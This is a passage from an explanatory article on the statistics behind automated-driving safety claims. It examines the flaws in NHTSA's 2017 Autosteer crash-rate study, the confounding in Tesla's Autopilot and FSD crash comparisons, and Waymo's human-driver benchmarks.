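Even this correction is lopsided, because it keeps the same cars' "after" miles. About two-thirds of the cars in the study contributed miles only to the "after" side, and they supplied roughly half of that side's total. The study therefore largely compared different cars, which loses the main advantage of a before-and-after design. Keeping only the cars with exact readings or a gap, which have miles on both sides, gives 68 crashes in 64.7 million miles before and 109 in 116.1 million after. The crash rate then falls by 11 percent, with an interval of 0.66 to 1.21 for the ratio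 of the two rates.

### Where the missing miles could go

Dropping cars doesn't recover the missing miles. When data are missing and nobody knows why, an analyst can at least try the most extreme values the missing data could have and see how much the answer changes. This is called bounding.

For the 8,881 cars with a gap between readings, the unassigned distance comes to some 58 million miles, about 2.6 times all the "before" miles that NHTSA counted for them. Each of those miles belongs on one side or the other. Keeping the crash counts fixed, the possibilities look like this:

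| Where the 58 million miles go | Crashes per million miles before | Crashes per million miles after | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All before Autosteer | 0.45 | 0.71 | up 60 percent |
| Half on each side | 0.70 | 0.49 | down 30 percent |
| All after Autosteer | 1.59 | 0.37 | down 77 percent |

The rates would be equal if about 71 percent of the gap belonged to "before". Neither extreme is likely, since it would require every car to have received Autosteer at the same end of its gap, but the records don't show where between the extremes the true split lies.

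Quality Control Systems Corp. argues that the missing miles mostly distort the "before" rate, because the gaps are concentrated among cars with the fewest recorded "before" miles. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a car whose last "before" reading came early tends to have a long gap regardless of when during the gap Autosteer was installed. A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. Splitting the missing miles evenly between the two periods would more than double the "before" miles but increase the "after" miles by less than half, so leaving them out inflates the "before" rate more.

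Across the whole study, counting all 58 million miles as "before" would turn the 39 percent fall into a rise of about 16 percent, while counting them all as "after" would make it a fall of 51 percent. Both calculations still include no "before" miles for the 14,260 cars with only a later reading. Adding about 41 million miles to the "before" total would cancel the fall. Those 14,260 cars would have driven that distance if they had averaged 2,900 miles each before installation. The cars with exact readings averaged about 7,400, though the others may have received Autosteer much sooner after delivery.

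The original interval of 0.48 to 0.79 takes the miles as given, so it contains no hint of any of this.

### The opposite result

The reanalysis became known for finding a 59 percent increase in the crash rate, from 0.76 to 1.21 airbag crashes per million miles, among the 5,714 cars whose exact mileage at installation is known. These are the only cars in the study with complete mileage before and after installation, so the missing-miles problem does not affect them. Someone who distrusts the 40 percent fall might therefore use the 59 percent rise instead.

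The rise is based on 13 percent of the cars and 96 crashes, 32 before Autosteer and 64 after. The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 1.04 to 2.43, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no change to more than a doubling. Two more crashes before Autosteer would have put the lower end below 1.

These cars are also not a random sample of the fleet. After installation they had 1.21 airbag crashes per million miles, while the cars with a gap had 0.71 and the cars with only a later reading had 0.59. All of them had Autosteer by then. Missing miles can't explain the difference, because adding them would reduce the two lower rates further. Either the cars with exact readings had unusual drivers or roads, or Tesla recorded their crashes or mileage differently. Nobody outside the company knows why only some cars have exact readings, so a rise in the crash rate among those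 cars may not apply to the rest.

Quality Control Systems Corp. also fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds that a stretch of driving includes an airbag crash, counting each car's driving before and after installation as separate stretches. For the same mileage, the odds of a crash were 2.4 times as high after installation, with an interval from 1.57 to 3.8. This estimate is questionable because, in the same model, longer stretches had lower odds of a crash, even though more driving gives more opportunities to crash.

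One possible reason is that an airbag crash takes a car off the road for repairs, or for good, and so shortens the stretch. Mileage would then be partly a result of the crash, and adjusting for it could mislead. Another possible reason is that even these records are inaccurate. The reanalysis mentions both possibilities and does not claim that the data are reliable. *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked* (Niedermeyer, 2019) harshly criticizes the regulator but also describes the increase as hardly definitive.

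### What complete mileage would not fix

Even if Tesla had recorded the exact odometer reading at every installation, the study would have measured what happened after cars received Autosteer, not what happened while drivers were using it. This limits how large an effect to expect. If drivers had Autosteer on for the miles that carried 20 percent of their crash risk, and it prevented every crash on those miles, airbag crashes would have fallen by 20 percent, unless Autosteer also improved their driving when it was off. For a 39 percent drop, even a flawless system would have had to be on for miles that carried 39 percent of the risk. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, although the software did not prevent drivers from using it elsewhere.

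Tesla also added other safety features over the same period. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* describes a software update in March 2015 that brought automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warning to Model S cars built since October 2014. Autosteer followed in October 2015, so some of the "before" miles lacked safety features that were standard by the "after" miles. NHTSA quotes an estimate that automatic braking of the kind carmakers had promised would prevent 40 percent of rear-end crashes. Niedermeyer suspected early on that automatic braking, rather than Autosteer, had produced the improvement. Braking probably can't account for the 39 percent fall alone, because not all airbag crashes are rear-end crashes and many of the "before" miles already had the feature, but it would bias the result in Autosteer's favour.

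Leaving out scrapped cars biases the comparison the other way, against Autosteer. The study included a car only if it eventually received Autopilot. A car destroyed in a crash in the summer of 2015 never got Autosteer, so its crash is missing from the "before" count, while a crash that destroyed a car in the spring of 2016 is in the "after" count. Medical researchers call this immortal time bias. It arises, for example, when a study counts patients as treated only if they lived long enough to receive the drug, and then includes the time they spent waiting for it.

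The effect could be large enough to explain the 59 percent rise. The cars with exact readings had 32 airbag crashes before installation. If there were 19 more in similar cars that were then scrapped, the crash rates before and after installation would be equal. That would mean a little over a third of airbag crashes in the earlier period destroyed the car. Nobody has published the real number of such crashes, but the records contain a hint that many are missing. Of the 86 cars with an airbag crash before installation, 83 went back on the road and were driven further with Autosteer.

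The crash counts may have other gaps. Tesla relied largely on its cars to report their own crashes, and according to the reanalysis, a car wrecked at high speed in a rural area might be unable to send a report. The ratio would be unaffected if Tesla missed the same share of crashes in both periods, but if its reporting system improved between them, Autosteer would look worse than it was.

The usual way to account for changes over time is to use a control group. Tesla had sold Model S and Model X cars of the same years that never received Autopilot and could have served as one, but NHTSA did not ask for their records. Suppose that the rate in cars with Autosteer fell from 1.0 to 0.6 crashes per million miles, while the rate in cars without it fell from 1.0 to 0.75 over the same months. Better brakes, milder weather or more experienced owners could explain the fall in cars without Autosteer,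 and the other cars would have been expected to improve by the same amount. Autosteer might then account only for the further fall from 0.75 to 0.6, a reduction of 20 percent rather than 40.

This method, known as difference-in-differences, can work even if people who pay thousands of dollars for Autopilot are better or worse drivers than people who don't, as long as that difference stays constant. It fails if the groups would have changed differently even without Autosteer, for instance because one group included more new owners who were still getting used to the car. The scrapped cars would also need separate treatment. The reanalysis suggests following each car from its first mile and recording the mileage of any crash, so that a car counts as "before" until it receives Autosteer or is scrapped.

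Researchers at an insurance institute did compare claims for these models with and without Autopilot, with mixed results.

### NHTSA's own account

Tesla kept citing the regulator's finding. In March 2018, Walter Huang died in California when his Model X hit a highway barrier with Autopilot on. The company responded that the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40 percent.

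NHTSA contradicted this in May, while it was still fighting the lawsuit. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the agency called its work a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" and did not examine whether Autosteer was engaged. The agency had compared airbag deployment rates only to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which might have justified further investigation.

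That is a reasonable purpose, and a rough calculation can serve it, since a regulator looking for defects doesn't need to prove that a feature saves lives. But this calculation was badly suited even to finding a problem, because counting 18 earlier crashes but not the corresponding miles inflated the "before" rate and could have hidden a real increase after installation. The agency also gave this explanation 15 months after it had published the result as a plain statement about what the data showed, in a report that did not describe the calculation as cursory.

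When the reanalysis appeared in February 2019, NHTSA said it was reviewing the report "with interest" and would comment as appropriate, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla replied that the analysis covered only about 0.5 percent of the miles its cars had driven by then. It had also begun to publish its own crash figures. Neither point answers the criticism, because data from later miles cannot show whether NHTSA calculated the earlier rates correctly. The later data also describe different cars, since Tesla substantially changed Autopilot's hardware in October 2016, three months after the regulator's data ended in July 2016.

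Smith told the same outlet that an overworked NHTSA office had done "a back of the envelope calculation", which had probably taken on more significance than anyone intended. The released data cannot establish whether Autosteer reduced or increased airbag crashes. To find out, NHTSA would have needed the mileage at each installation and each crash, a record of when Autosteer was on, and the same crash and mileage records for the cars that never had it.

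## Manufacturers' fleet averages and the mix of roads, drivers and cars

Tesla's own crash figures have one clear advantage over the regulator's "almost 40 percent", because its cars record how far they drive with driver assistance on and how far with it off. The company has published such figures since 2018, first for Autopilot and now for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD also handles city streets, while the driver watches the road. In November 2025 Tesla claimed that drivers using FSD have seven times fewer major collisions. A year later it claimed nine times fewer, and its executives have said ten.

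Most of the sevenfold difference comes from comparing new Teslas with the much older average American car, and airbag crashes with a broader class of crashes. Teslas using FSD go about 2.5 times as far between major collisions as similar Teslas driven by hand, or about 1.9 times as far after adjusting for road type. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the remaining difference the software causes.

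### How Tesla calculates the figures

Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives the numbers behind the sevenfold claim. Cars using FSD in North America had 715 major collisions in just over 3.6 billion miles, or one per 5.1 million miles. Tesla put the US average at one per 699,000 miles. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* covers a later update, which lists 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million.

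Tesla defines major and minor collisions in *Article 39*, a set of data and methods that supports its application for approval in Europe. A major collision sets off an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once. In a minor collision, no such restraint fires, but the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts collisions regardless of who caused them.

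Tesla counts a collision as an FSD collision if FSD was on at any point in the last five seconds before impact. A crash therefore stays on FSD's record if the driver takes control two seconds before impact, but not if the driver takes control eight seconds before.

For the US average, Tesla divides the miles that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes that left at least one passenger vehicle needing a tow. The federal sources don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so the company uses the split from its own cars. If Teslas driven by hand crash on highways at half their overall rate, Tesla assumes that the same is true of the whole country. Nobody has measured the national figure for minor collisions, so Tesla estimates it from the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own fleet, and its claim of seven times fewer minor collisions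 relies on that estimate.

### How the mix of roads can create a difference

Suppose that driver assistance has no effect on safety. With or without it, drivers have 0.2 crashes per million miles on highways and 1.0 per million in cities. But people mostly use the assistance on highways, which make up 90 percent of the miles with it on and only 40 percent of the miles with it off. The overall rates per million miles are then

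with assistance: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28

without assistance: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.68

The rate ratio is 0.28 / 0.68, or 0.41, so the assistance appears to prevent 59 percent of crashes when it has prevented none.

The mix of roads can even make a system that is worse on every kind of road look better overall, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If assistance raised the crash rate by half everywhere, to 0.3 on highways and 1.5 in cities, the overall rate with assistance would be 0.42, still 38 percent below the rate without it. To avoid this error, analysts can compare crash rates on each type of road separately or recalculate both overall rates for the same mix of roads.

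### Goodall's adjustment of the Autopilot figures

Tesla's early reports made that remedy difficult because they gave miles per crash but not the number of miles, the number of crashes or the type of road. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, filled the gaps with data from two studies that recorded people's everyday driving.

One was a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Many of their miles were driven around Boston. Roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, accounted for 93 percent of the miles with Autopilot on and 30 percent of the miles with it off. The other study followed about 3,500 American drivers between 2012 and 2014. They had 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

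In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures came to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot on and 48.8 with only the car's active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. If x is Autopilot's crash rate on freeways, its rate elsewhere is 2.01x, and

0.93x + 0.07 × 2.01x = 23.9

This gives a rate with Autopilot of 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Goodall then applied the national mix of roads, with 28 percent of miles on freeways, and got 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or 38.6. The same steps raise the rate without Autopilot only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5, because those drivers already had roughly the national mix. Autopilot's advantage that quarter falls from 51 percent to 22 percent.

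Across the eleven quarters from mid-2018 to early 2021, adjusting the crash rates reduces Autopilot's average advantage from 43 percent to 10 percent. In two of those quarters, the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

The 10 percent depends heavily on the factor of 2.01, which comes from other people driving other cars. Putting different factors into Goodall's formula gives very different answers:

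| Crash rate on other roads, relative to freeways | Where the factor comes from | Average crash rate with Autopilot, relative to driving without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Airbag crashes alone, in the same study of 3,500 drivers | 47 percent lower |
| 2.01 | Severe and police-reportable crashes in that study, Goodall's choice | 10 percent lower |
| 2.3 | The value at which the difference disappears | equal |
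| 3.5 | Major collisions of Teslas driven by hand in 2025 | 33 percent higher |

The lowest and highest factors are poor choices for Autopilot in 2018. The 0.9 comes from only about nine airbag crashes, and the 3.5 uses a narrower definition of a highway than Goodall's. But the table shows that Tesla's early reports cannot establish whether Autopilot helped at all, because the choice of roads could explain all of their 43 percent or almost none of it.

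Extending the series is also difficult because Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022, replacing the three original categories with two, driving with Autopilot and driving without it (Goodall, 2023, *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*).

### What Tesla's data by road type show

Tesla began to separate highway from other miles in its safety report of November 2025, six months before Reuters investigated its claims. The data it prepared for European regulators go further, with four types of road. They cover North America from January to October 2025 and compare FSD on Tesla's newer hardware with Teslas that people drove by hand with active safety features:

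| Type of road | Major collisions with FSD | Major collisions driving by hand | Difference in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 in 1,206 million miles | 2,430 in 11,409 million | 45 percent lower |
| Main through roads | 29 in 201 million | 1,153 in 2,511 million | 69 percent lower |
| Busier town streets | 162 in 423 million | 6,275 in 8,258 million | 50 percent lower |
| Local streets | 49 in 82 million | 2,810 in 2,812 million | 40 percent lower |
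| All roads | 382 in 1,912 million | 12,668 in 24,990 million | 61 percent lower |

Highways made up 63 percent of the FSD miles and 46 percent of the other drivers' miles. If the FSD drivers had used the same mix of roads as the other drivers but kept their own crash rate on each type, the overall difference would shrink from 61 percent to about 48 percent. The mix of roads explains some of FSD's advantage, but much less of it than Goodall calculated for Autopilot. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference, since even on local streets, where FSD had only 49 collisions, the 95 percent interval runs from 21 to 55 percent fewer collisions.

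This is much better evidence than the sevenfold claim, but four types of road are still a coarse division. An empty highway on a clear morning and the same highway in a snowstorm at rush hour fall into one category. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and advises readers to treat the results as "observational associations". But in the same document it calls FSD "demonstrably safer than manual driving", a causal claim that contradicts this advice.

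### Older cars and different crashes

In the 2025 data, Teslas driven by hand with active safety features went about 2.0 million miles per major collision, already 2.8 times the US average. The sevenfold advantage over the US average is therefore roughly the product of a factor of 2.8 that has nothing to do with FSD, 1.3 from the mix of roads, and 1.9 that the mix of roads doesn't explain.

Part of the 2.8 comes from the age of the cars. The average car on North American roads is more than 12 years old, and many cars that old lack automatic emergency braking. A comparison of Tesla's own cars suggests how much this could matter. Early Model S and Model X cars without active safety features had 189 major collisions in 161 million miles. Newer Teslas, also driven by hand on a similar mix of roads, had a 57 percent lower rate. The safety features may not account for the whole difference, since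 people who drive old Teslas may differ from people who drive new ones.

For someone deciding whether to turn FSD on, the relevant comparison is with the same car with FSD off. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* makes this point about the November 2025 report. On highways, FSD's advantage falls from a factor of 5.9 to 1.8 when the baseline is Teslas driven by hand instead of the US average.

The US average and Tesla's own figure also count different crashes. If a car needs a tow because of a broken wheel or a leaking radiator but no airbag has gone off, the crash counts in the US average but not as a major collision in a Tesla. The definition can greatly change the crash rate. The 3,500 drivers in the study Goodall used had 27 airbag crashes per 100 million miles, 257 severe crashes of any kind, and 668 crashes that were either severe or police-reportable. The US average Tesla uses is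 143 crashes per 100 million miles.

FSD's rate in the November 2025 report was about 20, which is 86 percent below 143 but only about a quarter below 27. The 27 is too uncertain to use as a benchmark because it comes from about nine crashes in cars from more than a decade ago. Still, an airbag benchmark would be the natural choice for an airbag count, and federal crash data include a category for airbag deployments.

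Some of the mismatches make Tesla look worse by lowering the US crash rate. The US figure leaves out crashes that nobody reported to the police, and its mileage includes trucks and motorcycles even though it counts only crashes in which a passenger vehicle was towed. Tesla cites official estimates that police never hear about 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 32 percent of those with injuries, though the unreported share is probably smaller for crashes that require a tow truck.

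As in the Autosteer study, Tesla's count can omit crashes that damage the car too badly for it to send data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data for this reason. These omissions would make any Tesla look safer than the average car, whether or not FSD was on.

### Who is driving

Age affects crash rates, and Tesla owners tend to be older than other drivers. In a 2018 survey of 424 owners, fewer than 1 percent were under 25, compared with 12 percent of licensed drivers. Fifty-eight percent were 55 or older, compared with 34 percent of licensed drivers. In the study of 3,500 drivers, those under 25 had 1,413 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles, and those aged 55 to 74 had 604.

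Weighted by the ages of all licensed drivers, these rates average 685 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 617 when weighted by the ages of Tesla owners. Goodall estimates that a fair comparison with the general public would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by about 11 percent (685 / 617 ≈ 1.11). The correction is the same whether Autopilot is on or off, so it changes the comparison with the US average but not the comparison between Teslas driven with Autopilot and without it.

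Income is harder to adjust for. Goodall notes that highly educated, middle-aged people are more likely to buy luxury cars and less likely to crash. Koopman adds that FSD owners may live in wealthier areas with better roads. Neither estimates the size of these effects.

Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas removes many of these differences but not all, because people who pay for FSD may drive differently from Tesla owners who don't. Koopman divides Tesla's 6.4 billion FSD miles by the roughly 2.9 million US cars equipped for FSD and gets an average of about 2,200 FSD miles over each car's life so far. FSD therefore accounts for a minority of these cars' miles, and some owners probably use it far more than others.

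### When drivers turn the system on and off

Even when the driver and car are the same, the driver chooses when to use FSD. Drivers often turned Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, which are both riskier than staying in a lane. Some driver assistance features do not work in rain or snow, and there are reports of FSD shutting off in sun glare. The hardest miles then count as human driving.

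This selection would have to be strong to explain by itself the 48 percent difference that remains after adjusting for road type. Suppose that difficult miles, with rain, glare, roadworks or heavy traffic, carry five times the crash risk of easy miles on the same type of road. If they make up 5 percent of the miles with FSD on and 33 percent of the miles driven by hand, there would be 48 percent fewer crashes per mile with FSD on, even if FSD prevented none. An imbalance that large is perhaps unlikely, but a smaller one could have the same effect if FSD's users are also more careful drivers.

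Tesla's study of lane changes includes only cars with the newer hardware whose owners have opted in to FSD, which reduces the differences between the cars and drivers being compared. On highways, these cars had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million by hand, a 99 percent lower rate with FSD. FSD may well be good at changing lanes, since its cameras cover the blind spots. But the owners made about 40 percent of their highway lane changes by hand, including ones they chose to make themselves, such as squeezing into a closing gap before an exit. It is reasonable to suspect that this selection contributed to the 99 percent reduction, which is much larger than the 45 percent reduction in major collisions on highways.

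Tesla's tests in Europe reduce the selection, because the company trained its test drivers to intervene as little as possible. One measure was how often automatic emergency braking activated, a sign that the car had come close to a crash. On local streets in North America, ordinary owners using FSD had 84 percent fewer activations per mile than people driving by hand. On local streets in Europe, the test drivers using FSD had 683 per million miles, slightly more than the 654 for people driving by hand. The European result is weak evidence because the test drivers had only 37 activations in 54,000 miles, and FSD had at least 70 percent fewer activations on the other types of road. But it suggests that owners' choices may account for part of the North American result on local streets.

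Tesla's five-second rule can also miss crashes that FSD helped to cause. If a driver takes control eight seconds before such a crash, Tesla counts it as a crash by a human driver. Under the Standing General Order, companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA found that the hazard was visible at least five seconds before impact in 59 of 109 Autopilot crashes, and more than ten seconds before in 19 of them, so the events leading to a crash can begin before Tesla's five-second window.

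This rule probably can't explain the whole difference. To cancel the remaining 48 percent, the 2025 data would have to include about 360 more major collisions with FSD, on top of the 382 already counted. A 30-second window also has the drawback of counting a driver who leaves the highway, turns FSD off and hits a post in a car park. Tesla could avoid the argument over which window to use by publishing crash counts grouped by how long it had been since FSD was last on.

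### The claim of "ten times safer"

In May 2026 Reuters published Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy's investigation of Tesla's safety claims. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal summarized its findings in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). After Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, its finance chief said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one with a human driver. The chair of the board repeated the claim, and Elon Musk showed a chart with "85% less crashes". Even the chart doesn't support the claim, because 85 percent fewer crashes would make the car about 6.7 times safer, not 10.

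Reuters objected mainly to comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes and new Teslas with the older national fleet. Both objections are sound. Former Tesla workers who labelled video from the cars also told Reuters they distrusted the system. They described a car hitting a concrete wall and others nearly striking children. Such incidents deserve investigation, but they do not show how often the cars crash.

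In June, a second Reuters investigation used correspondence obtained through public-records requests to show that Tesla had presented its figures to European regulators. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a slide claiming that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. A Tesla policy manager also told Swedish officials that FSD could have prevented 32,000 deaths and 1.9 million injuries, according to *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (The News International, 2026).

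In its estimate of 32,000, Tesla assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the United States, including trucks and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. Recently, 36,000 to 40,000 people a year have died on US roads. Six-sevenths of that is 31,000 to 34,000, so Tesla seems to have applied its ratio for major collisions directly to deaths. Its data doesn't support that step, because its safety report gives no death rate for FSD.

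RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD in April 2026 and is seeking approval across the European Union. It told Reuters that it had tested the system itself and had not relied on marketing claims or outside statistics, but would not confirm whether it had checked the American figures. Tesla's document for European regulators describes a months-long audit of the collision data with RDW, which checked for duplicate records and whether FSD was on. Such an audit can make the counts more reliable but cannot remove differences between drivers or conditions.

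Swedish officials said they would "look behind headline figures", according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, wanted Tesla to give the data to a university to check independently. On 16 June, the two senators wrote to NHTSA to ask whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. They wanted an answer by 6 July.

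Tesla argues that the US average only reinforces its main evidence, the comparison of its own cars with and without FSD, where it considers the benefit "clear and undeniable". This is the better comparison, but it gives a factor of about 2.5 before any adjustment for road type, not seven or ten, and it does not control for drivers' choices. Tesla has since used the better baseline in Europe, where it claims 4.1 times fewer crashes than Teslas driven by hand, over 102 million kilometres of customer driving in five countries (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*).

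### A flawed comparison is not evidence of danger

None of these criticisms shows that FSD causes crashes. If a comparison is unfair, FSD's true safety benefit could be smaller than published or zero, or FSD could be harmful, and the criticism alone doesn't establish which. Koopman thinks Tesla's November 2025 report supports no useful conclusions, and writes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than driving without it.

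Critics of FSD can make the same mistake as Tesla. The newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) points to a rise in the airbag crashes that Tesla reported to NHTSA. In the first nine months of 2026 there were 414 away from highways, up 186 percent from the year before, and 536 on highways, up 160 percent. Those increases mean little without the miles driven on each type of road, and they include no comparison with human drivers.

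The article also notes that FSD's overall record has worsened while the share of its miles away from highways rose from 36 to 42 percent. At the 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7 percent, even if the system became no worse on any road.

### The data that would settle it

The senators want NHTSA to require companies to disclose miles driven, the number of vehicles, crash severity, road type, operating conditions and the data behind any public safety claim. Outsiders could then check Tesla's arithmetic and adjust for more than road type, but fleet-wide totals would still mix different drivers.

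Researchers would need anonymous records for individual cars, showing the owner's age group and the miles driven with FSD on and off, broken down by road, hour and weather. For each crash, they would need the time since FSD was last on, the change in speed, and whether there was an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. They would also need to match the records with police or insurance data to find crashes that the cars did not report. They could then compare the same person driving the same roads in similar conditions with FSD on and off.

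Even then, a driver may take over for a reason that no sensor records. Comparing all the driving of people who have FSD with all the driving of people who don't, whether or not the system was on, would avoid this problem. Tesla could make the groups comparable by giving free access to a random half of the owners who lack it. If those owners used FSD for 20 percent of their driving, and it halved their crashes in that portion, their total crashes would fall by about 10 percent. At the 2025 crash rate for Teslas driven by hand, detecting that fall with 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power would take about 2.9 billion miles in each group. Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States, which drive over 30 billion miles a year in total, so a million cars in each group would cover that distance in about three and a half months.

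## Driverless fleets compared with human drivers

A driverless taxi avoids the problem that weakens Tesla's comparisons, because no driver chooses when to turn the system on. Tesla can compare its cars with the same models driven by hand, but Waymo has no human drivers doing the same job in the same cars, so its researchers have to estimate a human crash rate from public records.

According to one analysis, Waymo's driverless cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers through June 2026, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, used a different method on older data and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The injury result holds under every reasonable change to the benchmark. The serious-injury figure depends on only three crashes, and the evidence on minor crashes is much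 weaker.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

The researchers calculate the human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, to match how a fleet counts its own. They divide this count by miles driven to get a rate for each city, then average the cities' rates, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each.

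A citywide average would still be unfair to Waymo, because taxis spend more of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving in the centre, their average is 3. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre might also have 3 crashes per million miles. Human drivers with the fleet's mix of streets would have 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2, or 5, so the fleet's crash rate is 40 percent lower than theirs would be on the same streets.

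Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing the map into cells of about half a square mile and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Using data through July 2024, Waymo calculated that this weighting raised the human rate of injury crashes by 29 percent, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, and the human rate of airbag crashes by 18 percent. Waymo publishes the miles and human crashes for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

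The method can't account for differences within a cell, such as between a main road and the side street behind it. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, when taxis probably do more of their driving than private cars do. If so, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

The last adjustment is for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo's researchers divide the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. The estimate combines police and insurance data with a national phone survey, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit every city. The company does not apply this correction to airbag crashes or serious injuries.

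Waymo's crash data come from its reports under the federal Standing General Order. A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of fault. The company left out injuries of unknown severity until October 2024, when it began counting them after two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, contacted it about the data. At the same time, it added a crash in which a rider fell off a minibike and the empty bike tumbled into a Waymo's path. The Waymo did not cause the rider's injuries, but human crash records would include a case like this.

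The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police databases don't count untouched vehicles either. If a car stops suddenly and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist, the car that stopped isn't counted, whether a person or software was driving it. This rule treats both sides equally, but it would hide a danger if driverless cars cause more of these crashes than people do.

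### What the record shows

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, applied these methods to 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. It found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

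Waymo has since updated the results regularly. By June 2026 the record was almost five times as long, at 271.3 million miles. The company publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, from which anyone can recover the counts. For serious injuries it gives a reduction of 94.82 percent, or 55 fewer crashes. The expected number is therefore 55 / 0.9482, or 58, and the actual number is 3. The same calculation gives the other rows:

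| Type of crash, through June 2026 | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 percent fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 percent fewer |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. For injury crashes, the 95 percent interval runs from about 79 to 85 percent fewer.

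The reduction varies greatly by type of crash:

| Injury crashes, through June 2026 | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | 96 percent fewer |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48 percent fewer |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97 percent fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93 percent fewer |
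| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86 percent fewer |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82 percent fewer |

The reduction in Waymo's crashes varies by crash type, which is evidence that the software itself makes a difference. If Waymo had failed to report crashes, or if the benchmark were too high for every crash type, all types should fall by roughly the same proportion. Instead, the reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, where the driver in front can do least to avoid being hit. IIHS also found this contrast in its own analysis, in which Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often.

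Some of the reduction in injuries has nothing to do with driving skill. A driverless car has no driver to hurt and is often empty between trips, and an empty Waymo that hit a tree would not add to the injury count. Counting crashes in which an airbag fires provides a check because, according to Waymo, airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo had no single-vehicle airbag crashes, where human drivers would have had 54, and its overall reduction in airbag crashes is the same 82 percent.

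### Three serious crashes

The 95 percent reduction is less certain than the other figures because it is based on a count of three, which could easily have been one or seven by chance. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for that count is 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the expected 58, that is a reduction of 85 to 99 percent, which is still very large.

Missing police reports are a greater concern. The human benchmark uses the severity that police officers recorded, so Waymo needs a police report to classify its own crashes the same way. It requests one whenever its federal crash report lists an alleged serious injury or death. If it can't obtain the police report before publication, it marks the case "unknown" and leaves it out of the three.

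Waymo may also miss serious injuries that the federal report lists as moderate. The company does not request police reports to check the severity of these injuries, even though an officer may have recorded them as serious. Both gaps can lower Waymo's count without affecting the count for human drivers.

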